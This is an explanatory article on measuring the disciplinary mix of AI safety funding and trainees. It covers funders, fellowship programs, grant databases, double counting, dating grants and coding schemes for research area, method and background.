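# Measuring the disciplinary mix of AI safety grants and trainees over time

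## What disciplinary mix means in AI safety, and why people count it

AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it is experimental work on existing models. Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal workings turn inputs into outputs, and others build evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Others look for ways to supervise systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. Governance researchers draft policy proposals, and some people work on philosophical questions, such as what it would take for a machine to have goals of its own. People in the field come from machine learning, but also from physics, philosophy, biology, economics and law. The disciplinary mix of AI safety is the share of its people, or of its money, in each discipline.

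AI safety has no agreed definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad test: a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They also argue that researchers who would probably accept this test still tend to treat work on algorithmic bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal, because they are thinking of catastrophes from future systems. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls AI safety "an area of machine learning research", while Wikipedia calls it "an interdisciplinary field". An analyst who starts from the Georgetown definition has partly determined the disciplinary mix before examining any records, because that definition places the field within machine learning.

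Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the border also affects who collaborates with whom, which work people take seriously, and which researchers governments listen to as experts. The literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that peer-reviewed work covers a wide range of risks across the life cycle of AI systems, well beyond threats to human survival. A count of journal articles therefore probably covers a wider field than a count of grants from donors worried about extinction.

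### Who pays and who trains

*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, says that companies and non-profits now do a growing share of AI safety research and that universities struggle to keep up. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the field's largest funder. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research (work on making AI systems act in accordance with human values), so non-profits depend on private donors. Many of those donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to wherever it will do the most good.

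The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest for people seeking grants, describes the main ones in 2026:

| Funder | What it does |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Formerly Open Philanthropy; spends mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and finds most grants through its own research |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises major donors on where to give and runs some funds of its own |
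| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Organises grant rounds with Jaan Tallinn's money, mostly against existential risk from AI |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit; supports work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
| Schmidt Sciences | Supports academic research, including some on AI safety |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | Makes small grants to individuals, independent researchers and new projects |
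| Manifund | Runs an open platform on which individual regrantors choose projects in public |
| OpenAI Foundation | Holds a large stake in OpenAI; a newcomer whose giving the *Bulletin* expects to be large in 2026 |

The *Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave more than twice as much in 2025 as the other funders in the digest combined, though many of its estimates are best guesses. Coefficient Giving also has about 70 full-time-equivalent staff on AI safety (two half-time staff count as one), while no other funder in the digest has more than 13. With money and staff this concentrated, a change in one funder's preferences could alter the disciplinary mix of the whole field, which is one reason analysts look at grants.

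Newcomers often enter through fellowships and short courses. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors in Berkeley and London. The PIBBSS fellowship recruits from a different pool. Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), which runs it, describes a three-month program that pairs researchers from neuroscience, evolutionary biology, dynamical systems, economics, political theory and similar fields with AI safety mentors. ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering, which a 2025 grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists as the grant's purpose. Iliad runs a mathematical course and fellowship. A prospective applicant asked under Iliad's *Announcing* post whether a physics degree with some proof-based coursework would be enough, and was told it would. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation founded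 in 2022, has recently begun making small grants of its own.

The same funder can pay for both research and training. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited applications for research, for training and mentorship programs, and for general-support grants, which fund an organisation as a whole rather than a named project.

### The dispute over outside disciplines

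Calls to bring in people from other fields go back at least a decade. In *Silo Busting in AI Research*, a Future of Life Institute article, Davey (2016) wrote that social scientists would have to be more involved if AI was to fit into society. Irving and Askell made a more specific case at OpenAI in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that when people teach an AI system their values by answering questions or judging its answers, the result depends on how people reason, and on their emotions and biases. Testing how well this works takes careful experiments on people, so they wanted researchers trained in experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and neighbouring fields. When it announced the paper, OpenAI said it planned to hire social scientists to work on this full time.

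The founders of PIBBSS, by contrast, thought that some of what biologists, neuroscientists and economists have learned from long study of intelligent behaviour in brains, ecosystems and markets might carry over to machines. In its review of the first fellowship, in 2022, PIBBSS called this knowledge an underserved resource for AI safety, but said it was sceptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it".

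A third complaint is about talent. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues that most researchers choose problems because they are easy, and blames the recruiting pipeline. Effective-altruist student clubs bring in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, who in his view lack the skill to make any progress on the hard problems. He thinks those problems require roughly the skill of a "physics postdoc", and that a machine-learning doctorate is not equivalent. Readers disagreed sharply. One reviewer praised his criticism of the pipeline, while another thought he was mainly complaining that most researchers do not share his taste for physics-style work.

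The history of deep learning is evidence against all this. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* doubts a well-known attempt to solve alignment through mathematical proof, arguing that basically all progress in deep learning has been empirical, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions". It predicts that progress in alignment will be empirical too. If so, the field mostly needs people who are good at running experiments on models. Employers seemed to agree when MATS interviewed 31 leading figures for its report *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. The large AI companies wanted experienced "Iterators", strong empiricists with machine-learning backgrounds, to clear a backlog of experiments.

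Hiring demand is good evidence of what current employers can use, but weak evidence of what AI safety requires. A company with a queue of experiments will ask for experimenters whether or not those are the right experiments, which is roughly Wentworth's complaint. The interviews are also soft evidence. MATS Research held another 23 in late 2025 and described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

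The machine-learning side has better support, unexpectedly, from PIBBSS, which recruits from other fields. PIBBSS accepted from the start that familiarity with machine learning matters. After its first summer, it reported that fellows who tried to connect their own fields to "prosaic" alignment, the kind that works with today's machine-learning methods, had lacked the technical knowledge they needed, and that the program had failed to teach it to them. PIBBSS took this as a reason to improve its teaching and, for such projects, to favour people with some prior exposure to machine learning, but did not conclude that it should stop recruiting biologists.

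The disagreement is largely about what the field is short of. If it has plenty of sound ideas and too few people to test them, a trained engineer is worth more than a philosopher. If the ideas are weak, more people will mostly produce more tests of weak ideas. The two sides also disagree about how fast people from one discipline can learn another. Wentworth has tried training people and thinks nothing replaces years of technical study, whereas PIBBSS expects a good scientist to pick up enough machine learning with help.

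Counting can settle whether funders and programs once made room for outside disciplines and then moved towards machine-learning specialists, a claim that often accompanies both questions. It cannot settle the questions themselves. The claim is worth checking because PIBBSS, in reviewing its 2024 fellowship, noted more work on present-day machine-learning systems than the year before and planned to restore some balance among research directions. Part of Wentworth's account of recruitment can also be checked. One of his critics wrote that he was simply wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars, and a list of those scholars and their degrees would show who was right.

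### Research area, background and method

People who want outsiders in AI safety are looking for different things. Irving and Askell want a way of working, controlled experiments on human subjects. PIBBSS wants knowledge that people bring from an earlier field. Wentworth wants a level of ability and treats physics training as a sign of it, though he says the degree itself does not matter and that he has only an undergraduate one. Before counting, an analyst therefore has to decide whether "discipline" means research area, background or method. A *research area* is the problem a grant or project works on, such as interpretability, evaluations or governance. A *background* is the academic field in which a person trained before the grant or fellowship. A *method* is how the work is done, such as machine-learning experiments, proofs, philosophical argument or fieldwork.

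Matthew Clarke, a fellow in the 2024 PIBBSS cohort, shows how much these can differ. His Cambridge doctorate was on computational models that help to find better drug combinations for breast cancer. His biography says he then "combined biology and computer science" at University College London to predict how cancers evolve. A count by background would put him under biology, though PIBBSS describes his fellowship as a transition from biomedical research to AI safety.

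By research area, his project was interpretability, and it had nothing to do with biology. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a language model's internal activity into separate features that a person can interpret, ideally each on its own. They ran text through two language models, recorded which features were active on each word or word fragment, and counted how often pairs of features were active together. They compared those counts with the counts expected if the features were independent, linked the features that co-occurred most strongly into clusters, and mapped each cluster with principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing many measurements to a few. They found that some features did work in groups. For example, one cluster responded to the word "of", and its features combined in different strengths to distinguish phrases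 such as "one of", "some of" and "all of".

His method fits neither label very well. Counting co-occurrences, drawing graphs and looking for clusters are statistical techniques, and cancer researchers use similar ones. *Prognostic hallmarks in AML*, an earlier commentary by Clarke, discussed a clustering method that other scientists had applied to protein measurements from leukaemia patients. An analyst therefore learns very little about a project's research area from knowing that it uses clustering.

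Two analysts could therefore look at the same cohort and publish different figures without either making a mistake. PIBBSS listed twelve fellows for 2024, so moving Clarke alone from a biology column to an interpretability column lowers biology's share by about eight percentage points. His background could also be classified as computer science, since his doctorate was on computational network models. Clarke is not the only such case. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* introduces Alistair Letcher as a student with a background in pure mathematics whose research revolves around reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Because the foundation lists his background and his research topic separately, a later analyst doesn't have to guess either one.

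Careful researchers blur the three meanings too. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics and sorted them into Technical, Sociotechnical, Governance and Normative groups. They describe these groups as backgrounds in the abstract and as primary research areas in the methods section, and they formed them partly by similarity of method. Of the 93 researchers, 77 identified with more than one research area, so a scheme that allows one area per person loses information about most of them.

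The same survey shows why method should have its own column. Technical researchers rated studies with human subjects as less useful, relative to other methods, than Sociotechnical researchers did, and they collaborated across disciplines less than the Sociotechnical and Governance groups. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, so their sample is poor evidence of each group's size, but the difference in attitude is still relevant to the dispute. A program could admit a dozen psychologists and assign them all to automated benchmarks. Its mix by background would become more varied, but it would have added none of the experiments on people that Irving and Askell had asked for.

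### Money, trainees and workers

The mix also depends on whether an analyst counts money awarded, people trained or people working in the field, and Clarke would appear differently in each count. SFF, LTFF, the Cooperative AI Fund and the Foresight Institute paid for the 2024 fellowship, so a list of their grants would show money going to PIBBSS but would not mention a cancer researcher. A count of trainees would include him as one person in that year's intake, the group that a program admits. A count of people working in the field would include him only if he stayed and the analyst knew where to look.

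Measuring the disciplinary mix by grant money can give a different result from measuring it by number of people, even when both counts are accurate, because some kinds of work cost far more than others. One researcher told Bo and colleagues about a planned neuroscience study of people working with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, which fell through after the loss of a major grant. Another said computational work cost under $1,000 per paper. Had the neuroscience study gone ahead, a count of grant dollars would have given it as much weight as about 300 computational papers.

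Trainees also differ from workers in being a flow, meaning the people who arrive during a period, such as the cohort of about 20 that PIBBSS planned for its winter 2026 fellowship. Workers are a stock, meaning the total accumulated by a given date, such as everyone now employed in the field. The disciplinary mix of trainees can change sharply with little effect on the mix of workers. For example, if a field of 1,000 people is 20 percent non-specialist and takes in 100 newcomers who are 40 percent non-specialist, the overall share rises only to about 22 percent.

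Alumni totals are not quite stocks, because they include people who have since left the field. Adding totals from different programs can also count one person twice. After Clarke's PIBBSS summer, his page for *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* listed him as a research fellow at SPAR, another AI safety program, and as a visitor at University College London. Anyone who adds up the fellows of both programs will count him twice. A count limited to employees of AI safety organisations may leave him out.

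## Gathering the grant records

To build a dataset of grants, an analyst lists the funders, downloads their records, removes duplicates, assigns each grant to a year and marks what is missing. The analyst does not yet have to decide whether a grant is for interpretability or governance, but a mistake at this stage affects every share computed later.

### Listing the funders

Stephen McAleese's overview of AI safety funding, which he updated in January 2025 to cover 2024, is a useful starting list because it gives an amount for each funder. He counted only work meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, and left out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. He therefore included $13.2 million of the $19.86 million that SFF gave in 2024, and $4 million of LTFF's $5.4 million.

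| Funder or program | AI safety funding in 2024 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | $63.6M | 57% |
| SFF | $13.2M | 12% |
| US National Science Foundation, safe learning program | $10.0M | 9% |
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9M | 9% |
| Future of Life Institute | $5.0M | 4% |
| LTFF | $4.0M | 4% |
| AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | $3.0M | 3% |
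| Manifund | $1.5M | 1% |
| Other | $1.0M | 1% |
| **Total** | **$111.2M** | **100%** |

If Open Philanthropy had moved a tenth of its AI safety money from governance to interpretability, interpretability's share of the $111.2 million total would have risen by 5.7 percentage points. The same shift at LTFF would have raised it by less than half a point.

The Open Philanthropy figure may also be much too low. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2024 commitments at $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The difference may include fieldbuilding that McAleese left out and grants that appeared in the database after he looked. Using $168 million would almost double the 2024 total, to $215.6 million, and raise the funder's share from 57 to 78 percent.

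The analyst also needs a rule for pledges, since an announcement is not a grant record. McAleese estimated the Future of Life Institute's figure from its announced programs because it had not yet published a summary for 2024. According to the November 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have materialised. Nvidia's commitment of October 2026 consists of computing resources that the company values at $250 million over five years, and these have no obvious place in a dataset of cash grants.

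### What the records contain

*Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Open Philanthropy's list of its AI grants, has fields for title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. At launch, the public database from EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, listed the name of the fund, a project summary, the recipient and the payout. Manifund publishes the recipient, project description and amount, as well as the regrantor's name and reasons.

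None of these sources has a data field for a grantee's disciplinary background. Open Philanthropy's list includes $680,000 to Daniel Kang for research on AI benchmarks, but an analyst would have to find his CV to learn what field he trained in. Grants to institutions are even harder to classify. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $3.6 million for research on "AI Trends and Impacts", and the entry doesn't show whether the money paid economists or computer scientists. Analysts can therefore use grant records to count grants by research area, and sometimes by method, but rarely by background.

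The descriptions have also become shorter. EA Funds used to write payout reports explaining its managers' reasoning, but replaced them with the database because they took too much time. From 2012 until mid-2025, Coefficient Giving produced a page with a brief summary for most grants, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. A coder might have a paragraph about a grant from 2023 and little more than a title for one from 2026. If the share of "unclear" grants rises after 2025, the shorter descriptions are the first explanation to check.

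Filtering by the funder's label misses some AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy filed $1.6 million for the London Initiative for Safe AI under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", not under its AI heading. It also filed two AI safety grants to the University of Texas at Austin under different focus areas. An analyst should also search titles and recipients, particularly since the funder has renamed some categories.

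Some rows cover more than one grant. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses* combines two grants worth $1,167,513, and another of its rows covers six grants totalling $20,000, all prizes for a student-style coding contest. This hardly affects the mix measured by dollars, but it does affect the mix measured by number of grants.

 Splitting that entry, for the LLM Agents Hackathon, would add five grants to the count and no money.

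### Trace and the Donations List Website

Manifund released Trace, a free database of AI safety funding, in August 2026. At launch it covered $2.8 billion in over 4,500 grants, from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients, according to *Announcing Trace*. By 1 November the *Bulletin* reported that it covered $3.5 billion in over 4,900 grants. Users can look up a funder or a recipient, break the total down by cause area, download all the grant records and submit corrections.

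Manifund names 25 sources for Trace, two of which are only planned. They include funders' own databases, US tax returns, announcements by recipients and an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website. Manifund collects data from most of them automatically. The records from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds include many grants for animal welfare and other causes, so an analyst has to filter these out of Trace first.

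The filter depends on cause tags, and Manifund warns that AI assigns most of these and may get them wrong. Manifund describes tags that separate AI safety from causes such as animal welfare, but mentions none for research areas within AI safety, such as interpretability or governance. An analyst can use Trace to help find the grants but still has to code them.

Manifund enters a best guess for funders that do not report their giving. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps, has $47 million in Trace, but only 9 percent of that is itemised grants. The other $43 million or so is useful in a total for the whole field, but nobody can code it by research area, so it belongs under "unknown" in a disciplinary mix.

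Some of Trace's data comes from the Donations List Website, which Vipul Naik has been developing since January 2017 with contributions from Issa Rice. The site tracks individual donors and large foundations such as Gates and Ford, with a page for each donor, each recipient and many donor-recipient pairs. Rice writes in *Donations List Website* that its cause labels are "somewhat ad hoc", that the same cause could appear under different wordings, and that updates followed no fixed schedule. At Naik's request, Manifund tells Trace users that his data is preliminary and that he has not fully vetted it. Automatic collection should make Trace more current, but Trace may have inherited any old errors in Naik's records.

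### Counting each dollar once

Using both funders' databases and recipients' announcements can easily lead to counting the same money twice. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research non-profit FAR.AI reports its commitments for 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others. Most of that money is probably one grant of $28,675,000, which is listed in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. Counting both the announcement and the grant would credit FAR.AI with about $59 million, nearly twice what it raised.

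Matching rows by recipient, amount and date will catch exact duplicates but can miss others when two sources record different amounts for the same payment. For example, Open Philanthropy gave Trajectory Labs 359,100 Canadian dollars and converted this to about US$250,087. A source that used another day's exchange rate would show a different amount.

Regranting is harder to handle because the original grant and the regrants are both genuine records. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and by November 2026 BlueDot had made $9.15 million in grants. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, so an outsider can't tell which of its grants Coefficient Giving paid for.

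Counting regranted money twice can distort the mix. Suppose a donor gives $6 million to an interpretability laboratory and $4 million to a fund, which passes all of it to governance researchers. Interpretability received 60 percent of the $10 million. If an analyst adds up every grant and codes the donor's payment to the fund as governance, the total becomes $14 million and interpretability's share falls to 43 percent. Governance then appears to be the larger area, even though the analyst put every grant in a sensible category.

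The usual way to avoid double counting is to remove transfers between funders. *Historical EA funding data*, a count of giving within effective altruism, excludes money that Open Philanthropy and EA Funds directed through the charity evaluator GiveWell. The later *Historical EA funding data* (2025) omits Open Philanthropy grants that also appeared in the databases of GiveWell or EA Funds. To measure disciplinary mix, it makes sense to keep the final grant where possible, because its description is closest to the actual work. The part of the original grant that the intermediary has not passed on stays in the dataset as a remainder.

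To trace indirect funding, an analyst needs to know which recipients are also donors. Rice once used the Donations List Website to look for indirect funding from Open Philanthropy to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He searched for organisations that had received money from Open Philanthropy and donated to MIRI, and for employees of such organisations who had donated personally.

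McAleese's figures may contain similar overlaps. The National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on its program over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, which also gave LTFF $3.1 million in 2023.

### Putting grants in the right year

FAR.AI's $28.7 million covers three years but is recorded under a single date, September 2025. Spread evenly, it comes to about $9.6 million a year. The choice between counting a grant all at once and spreading it over its term matters more for Coefficient Giving's recent grants, which are larger. In 2026 it announced $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. The training organisation Kairos reports $50 million from the same funder for two years. If an analyst counts Epoch's whole grant in 2026, a chart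 will show funding for research on AI trends jumping that year and collapsing the next, even though the grant gives Epoch about $23 million a year.

The award year is better for testing the claim that funders moved towards machine-learning specialists, because that claim is about funders' decisions. For a claim about what researchers were working on, the money should be spread over the years of the grant. Recording both the award date and the duration allows either calculation. Large grants will make award-year shares vary more than they used to, because Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026.

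Late publication mainly affects the most recent years. Coefficient Giving usually publishes a grant within a few months, but sometimes waits for the recipient to announce it. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted 226 of Coefficient Giving's AI grants for 2025 in an earlier edition and 232 by November 2026. LTFF's recorded giving for 2026 rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in two weeks when EA Funds added seven back-dated grants. According to a comment on *EA Funds*, an analysis of the organisation's grants, the 2022 total for its global health fund rose from $4.8 million to $11 million about a year late. Grants reported in tax returns appear even later. Those that newly appear in the search tool Grantmakers.io were probably made 9 to 18 months earlier, or more, according to its page *The Dataset*.

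An apparent fall in the latest year may only mean that some grants have not yet appeared in the records. If policy grants take longer to appear than technical ones, that year will also look more technical than it was.

Published totals can go down, too. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure for its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because the funder had re-dated or reclassified some grants. SFF lowered the total for its 2026 main round by about $1.4 million after announcing it, and withdrew one recommendation after part of the money had been paid. Amounts for individual grants also change. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* shows $680,000 and the date of an update, September 2025, but not the earlier amount.

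An analyst should save a dated copy of every download so that others can reproduce the count. Sorting the records by date and by size before using them also helps to catch gaps and errors. Users of the *EA Grants Database*, a site that combines several funders' records, noticed that recent Coefficient Giving grants were missing and that the smallest "grants" looked like errors in reading the data. The site's developer fixed both problems.

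### Marking what is missing

Some of the largest grants may be missing from the database. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving described $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also described the Redwood grant and $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, is setting up to draw mathematicians into AI safety. On 1 November the *Bulletin* could find none of the three in the public database. They total at least $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants that Coefficient Giving's main AI fund listed for 2026. All three support technical work, so counting only the database grants would understate the technical share that year and omit the mathematicians' institute.

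Other gaps are deliberate. Coefficient Giving publishes the "vast majority" of its grants but withholds a few that could endanger recipients or make their work less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. This is more likely to affect governance grants than interpretability grants, so public records probably undercount governance, though outsiders can't tell by how much. LTFF's public database is also incomplete. EA Funds' payout chart shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million over the fund's life, while the database has 700 worth $30.6 million. What the missing grants funded is unknown.

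Even a complete grant record doesn't show which disciplines a general-support grant funds. On one page of Open Philanthropy's AI list, three of the 25 entries are for "General Support", to SeedAI, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They total $8.7 million, or 31 percent of the $27.9 million on the page. Including a grant for "Operating Expenses" to the research group Timaeus brings the share to 37 percent.

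A coder could put GovAI's grant under governance with little risk of error, but Open Philanthropy describes GovAI as both doing research and building a research community, so the split between research and capacity building is unknown. Epoch's grant is harder to classify because Epoch works on benchmarks, data and the economics of AI. The safest course is to report a range. If 40 percent of the money has a stated technical purpose and 31 percent has no stated purpose, the technical share could be from 40 to 71 percent. With a range that wide, a ten-point change between two years would be weak evidence of a trend.

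Grant databases also leave out what companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese estimated this at $32 million a year across OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied the size of each team by an average salary, then doubled the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. The estimate is old and rough, but spending on this scale would change the disciplinary mix. If half of the $111.2 million in 2024 grants went to machine-learning work, adding $32 million spent entirely on such work would raise the field's share from 50 to 61 percent.

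Government and university spending is only partly visible. Trace includes grants from the UK AI Security Institute, but not the salaries of government researchers. The institute's Alignment Project pools over £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences, and nobody has published how much each one gave. For academic research not funded by the usual donors, McAleese settled on about $1 million a year, but his estimates ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, depending mostly on how much ordinary university work he counted as AI safety.

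## Writing the categories and coding consistently

Before 2004, each large British health funder could say how much it spent on cancer research, but nobody could safely add the figures together. According to the Medical Research Council's *Health research*, definitions, methods and timescales differed between organisations, which made "a messy and inconsistent picture". The funders dealt with this by agreeing on one set of categories. AI safety funders have no such agreement, so an analyst analysing their grants has to write a coding scheme, which is a list of categories with rules for assigning records to them. A coder, either a person or a language model, then applies the scheme to each grant.

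### Home-made lists and general classifications

AI safety organisations made most of their existing category lists for other purposes. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* is a guide for applicants to the winter 2027 fellowship, which has seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Policy and Governance, Strategy and Forecasting, Biosecurity, Systems Security, and Founding and Field-Building. These would overlap badly as coding categories because Empirical and Theory are methods, Biosecurity is a research area, and founding an organisation is an activity. Someone who tests biological AI models for dangerous capabilities does empirical work on biosecurity, and MATS lists the SecureBio AI team under both tracks and one mentor, Matthew Gentzel, under three. The Empirical track also includes interpretability, evaluations and control (ways of using a model safely even if it can't be trusted), so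 a large shift from one of these to another would not show in the track totals.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* uses a different kind of list, one made for counting, to estimate how much of the US National Science Foundation's AI funding went to "trustworthy AI". Analysts took a random sample of 100 grants a year for 2018 to 2022, read each title and abstract, and sorted the grants into interpretability, robustness or safety, fairness, privacy, capabilities, applications of AI in other fields, and "other". Each research category has a definition and an example. The fairness definition also excludes efforts to include researchers from underrepresented groups, which many abstracts described, because the category was for research on making models less biased. Without that rule, two careful coders could have read the same abstracts and reported different shares for fairness.

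An analyst could instead use a standard classification of research fields. The Health Research Alliance's *Research Categories in HRA Analyzer* describes one from Australia and New Zealand that covers all research, including the arts and humanities. The edition used in HRA Analyzer has 22 broad divisions and 157 narrower groups. This classification suits background well because almost any degree has a place in it, and two analysts using it can compare their figures for physics or philosophy.

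General classifications are poorly suited to coding research area because they have very few categories for AI. *Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining* (Shahi and Hummel, 2026) describes one example, the taxonomy of the Open Research Knowledge Graph. It lists artificial intelligence as a single entry under computer science, which comes under physical sciences and mathematics. Interpretability, evaluations and oversight would probably all fall under that entry, so an analyst would learn that technical AI safety work is computer science but not what kind.

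The Health Research Classification System, which British health funders agreed on, is a better model. Every award gets at least two codes. One is for the disease or area of health, out of 21, and the other is for the type of research activity, out of eight groups that run from basic biology to the organisation of health services. A trial of a malaria drug would get the codes Infection and Treatment Evaluation.

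The UK Clinical Research Collaboration's *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* (2023) shows that basic "underpinning" research fell from 33.6 percent of spending in 2004/05 to 16.3 percent in 2022, while the shares of only six of the 21 health categories changed by more than one percentage point. If the funders had coded by disease alone, they would have missed the biggest change in their spending. AI safety funding could likewise shift from mathematical proofs to machine-learning experiments while its division among research areas hardly changed.

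An AI safety analyst can borrow the structure of the health codes, but not the codes themselves. Even for health research, the codes are sometimes insufficient. When UKRI (2021), the UK's public research funding body, examined funding for disease prevention, it found that the standard codes did not capture enough detail on social and environmental causes. It added a new coding system but kept the standard classifications for areas of health and for vaccination. The equivalent for AI safety would be a standard field classification for background and a short specialised list for area and method.

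### How fine to cut, and how many labels to allow

The British system is deliberately coarse. In *United Kingdom health research analyses and the benefits of shared data*, Carter, Sherbon and Viney (2016) concede that it cannot separate Alzheimer's disease from other neurological research, but argue that another layer of codes would take a lot of staff time and defeat the purpose of a broad overview. AI safety has an additional reason to use coarse categories, since there are few grants to count. With eight categories, Coefficient Giving's 232 AI grants for 2025 would average 29 per category. With the British system's 48 activity subcodes, they would average fewer than five, and reclassifying a single grant could change a category's count by about a fifth.

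*Using Artificial Intuition in Distinct, Minimalist Classification of Scientific Abstracts* (2025) notes that many labels make a document easier to find, but a few distinct labels are better for describing how a research budget divides up, because each abstract is then counted only once.

Some grants, however, have two subjects. The British coders classify an award by its main purpose, or "centre of gravity", but may use more than one code. Under the Medical Research Council's *Methodology for MRC portfolio analysis*, an award typically has one or two activity codes, and a large or complex one may have up to four. The Federation's analysts gave each grant a primary label and added secondary and tertiary ones where a project seemed to have several aims. Trustworthy AI usually received between 10 and 15 percent of the money each year when counted by primary label, and about 18 percent over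 the five years when every project with at least a partial focus on it was included. Both figures are valid, but an advocate could pick whichever suited the argument, so a published share needs to come with its labelling rule.

If a grant has several labels, the analyst has to divide its dollars among them or the total will be too high. The British practice is to split the money equally. An award of £10,000 with two health categories and two activities becomes four lines of £2,500, one for each combination. The lines always add up to the award, but they can be far from how the grantee spent the money. As *A 10-year impact assessment of the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation (EME) programme* (2021) notes, each code on a project with four codes gets 25 percent of the project, however relevant that code is. If a $1 million interpretability grant included a $50,000 policy workshop, an equal split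 would credit governance with $500,000, ten times what the workshop cost.

Giving the primary label a larger weight, say 70 percent, would reduce that error, though 70 is also arbitrary. Grant budgets would show the actual split, but funders rarely publish them. The practical check is to calculate the shares twice, once by primary label only and once with equal splits, to see which findings depend on the weighting rule.

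Every scheme also needs somewhere to put grants that don't fit its other categories. A small "other" category doesn't necessarily mean that a scheme is thorough, because these grants may have been put elsewhere. In the British figures for 2022, "disputed aetiology and other" received only 0.3 percent of spending, while the largest category, "generic health relevance", received 24.8 percent. That category is meant for research that applies to all diseases, but Dimensions' *What is the background behind the Health Research Classification System (HRCS)?*, a help page from a research database, says that many grants end up there because they fit nowhere else.

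An AI safety scheme should separate the different kinds of grant that "other" can cover. A grant might span several areas, concern a known subject that is missing from the list, or have a description too thin to classify. It might also fall outside AI safety altogether. The Federation's analysts used "other" for this last kind, then removed those grants from their sample.

Thin descriptions are the most serious of these for recent AI safety grants. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) dropped 73 of 8,715 National Science Foundation education awards before coding because their abstracts were missing, had fewer than 40 substantive words or contained only administrative text. The same minimum would exclude many of Coefficient Giving's recent grants, which lack summaries. Dropping them would mean assuming that the undescribed grants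 resemble the described ones. It is safer to keep them in the total as "unclear" and show how much money they represent.

### A short model scheme

The scheme below has separate columns for area, method, background and purpose. Purpose has its own column because capacity building and general support are uses of money and would otherwise end up among the research areas, as Founding and Field-Building did among the MATS tracks.

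| Column | Values | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Research area | Interpretability; evaluations; oversight and control; other technical alignment; governance; AI trends and economic effects; several areas; other; unclear | Choose the problem that the project is trying to solve, whatever techniques it uses |
| Method | Machine-learning experiments; mathematical proof; philosophical argument; studies of people; legal and policy analysis; analysis of existing data; other; unclear | Choose the work that will take up most of the project |
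| Background | A division of a standard field classification; unknown | Use the lead researcher's highest degree completed before the grant; if it combined two fields, record both |
| Purpose | Research; capacity building; general support | Use two values only if the grant's title or summary names both |

Three grants already mentioned show how far coders can apply the scheme using the information funders publish: $680,000 to Daniel Kang for AI benchmarks, $3.6 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for "AI Trends and Impacts", and $28,675,000 to FAR.AI for "AI Safety Research and Field-building".

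| Grant | Research area | Method | Background | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kang | Evaluations | Machine-learning experiments | Unknown | Research |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | AI trends and economic effects | Unclear | Unknown | Research |
| FAR.AI | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown | Research; capacity building |

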